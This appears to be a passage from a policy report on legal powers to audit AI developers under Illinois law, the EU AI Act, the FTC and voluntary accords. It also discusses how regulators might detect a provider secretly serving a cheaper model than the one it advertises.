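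The audit covers only part of what the clinic wants to know. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published plan for *catastrophic risks* (incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage). They don't have to check whether customers get the advertised model or whether their bills are right.

The company publishes the report after removing trade secrets and other sensitive material, and sends the state the same redacted version. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Officials who suspect the company has hidden a bad finding would probably need a separate investigation to see it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, so customers can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million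 for later ones, far less than the EU's €600 million in the earlier example.

California and New York considered similar audits and dropped them. California lawmakers removed audits due to begin in 2030, one of the changes they made to address opposition, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York removed its requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Both states still require companies to publish safety plans. California's own expert report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification, as quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the campaign group ARI.

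DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would go further by having the federal government license the organisations that audit the largest developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea.

| Power | Who examines the owner | What they can get | If the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts chosen by the Commission | Anything appropriate to the evaluation, including weights and hosting infrastructure | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
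| FTC demand | FTC staff | Documents, testimony and written answers about possible deception | A court order, then penalties for contempt |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An auditor the owner hires | Materials reasonably necessary to check the owner's safety plan | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | An auditor the owner hires | Whatever the owner agrees to | No legal penalty under the accord |

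### Whether governments should force access

Owners worry most that compelled access will spread their secrets, because each additional person with access to the weights could leak them. The EU's rules bind experts to confidentiality, but they don't require experts to work on the owner's machines or forbid them to take the weights away. The Commission could also make the owner switch off its logs, which would remove the best record of a theft.

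The Commission sets the conditions of access, so it could fix most of this in its request. It could leave the weights on the owner's servers, limit how much data leaves each day, and have a neutral party keep the logs. The risk seems acceptable under those conditions, especially since an owner that shares its weights with cloud companies already trusts outsiders with them. Copying the weights to a government server would be harder to justify.

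Another objection is that officials lack the skill to use what they get. Even specialists struggle to evaluate AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI is changing faster than the methods for evaluating it. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the state senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then added qualifications, but an industry group still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective" judgements.

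Governments can hire experts, but strict independence rules reduce an already small pool of candidates, because many specialist evaluators have worked with the companies they would examine. EU rules require the Commission to consider candidates' recent contracts, but these don't automatically disqualify them. This is sensible because the most independent candidates may be the least experienced. Officials can also do some checks, such as comparing two hashes or reading a server log, without understanding a model's internal workings.

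Companies can also argue that voluntary audits are faster, and so far they have been. METR's team began work at Anthropic within weeks of the company's promise, and the accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, and the EU took two years after adopting the AI Act to bring its detailed access rules into force.

A company can hire an auditor quickly but take a long time to show them anything important. It can also end a voluntary audit when the findings become awkward, which is when customers most need it to continue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A voluntary audit backed by a legal power looks better than either alone, because the auditor can start at once and the owner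 knows that officials can demand whatever it withholds.

### What the law still leaves out

None of these laws gives the clinic a right to check the model for itself. It can ask for documentation, complain to an authority or sue under its contract. In a US lawsuit, a judge could order the host to hand over its routing records, but the clinic would first need enough evidence to bring a credible claim. Many contracts also require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. For a clinic that spends a few thousand dollars a year on summaries, the legal fees would quickly exceed anything it could win.

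The EU's power to inspect models also applies to their providers. If a reseller switches the clinic to a cheaper model, inspecting the original owner's weights won't reveal the switch. The FTC could investigate a reseller it can identify and reach, but most of the shadow APIs Zhang and colleagues found had no identifiable company behind them.

Even a regulator with full legal access has to know which model to examine. The Commission can order an owner to hand over the weights behind a product, but it relies on the owner's staff to identify the right file. A dishonest owner could hand over the large model it advertises while serving most customers a smaller one. The owner could face a heavy fine, but only if someone detected the substitution.

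Once it has the file, the Commission can buy answers through an ordinary customer account and compare them with answers from the weights it received, a comparison the clinic can't make with a closed model. It can also use the rank test, which is harder for the owner to recognise. This would probably expose a much smaller model, but could miss an 8-bit copy or a substitute that handles only a small share of requests.

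The Commission can demand access to the hosting infrastructure, so it could look for the weights on the servers. It would have to find the right machines among thousands, and the owner would know where to direct the inspectors. Attested hashes would make this much easier, because the Commission could match the file it examined to the one used to answer customers. The regulation lets officials inspect the hosting system, but it doesn't require owners to build one that produces these hashes.
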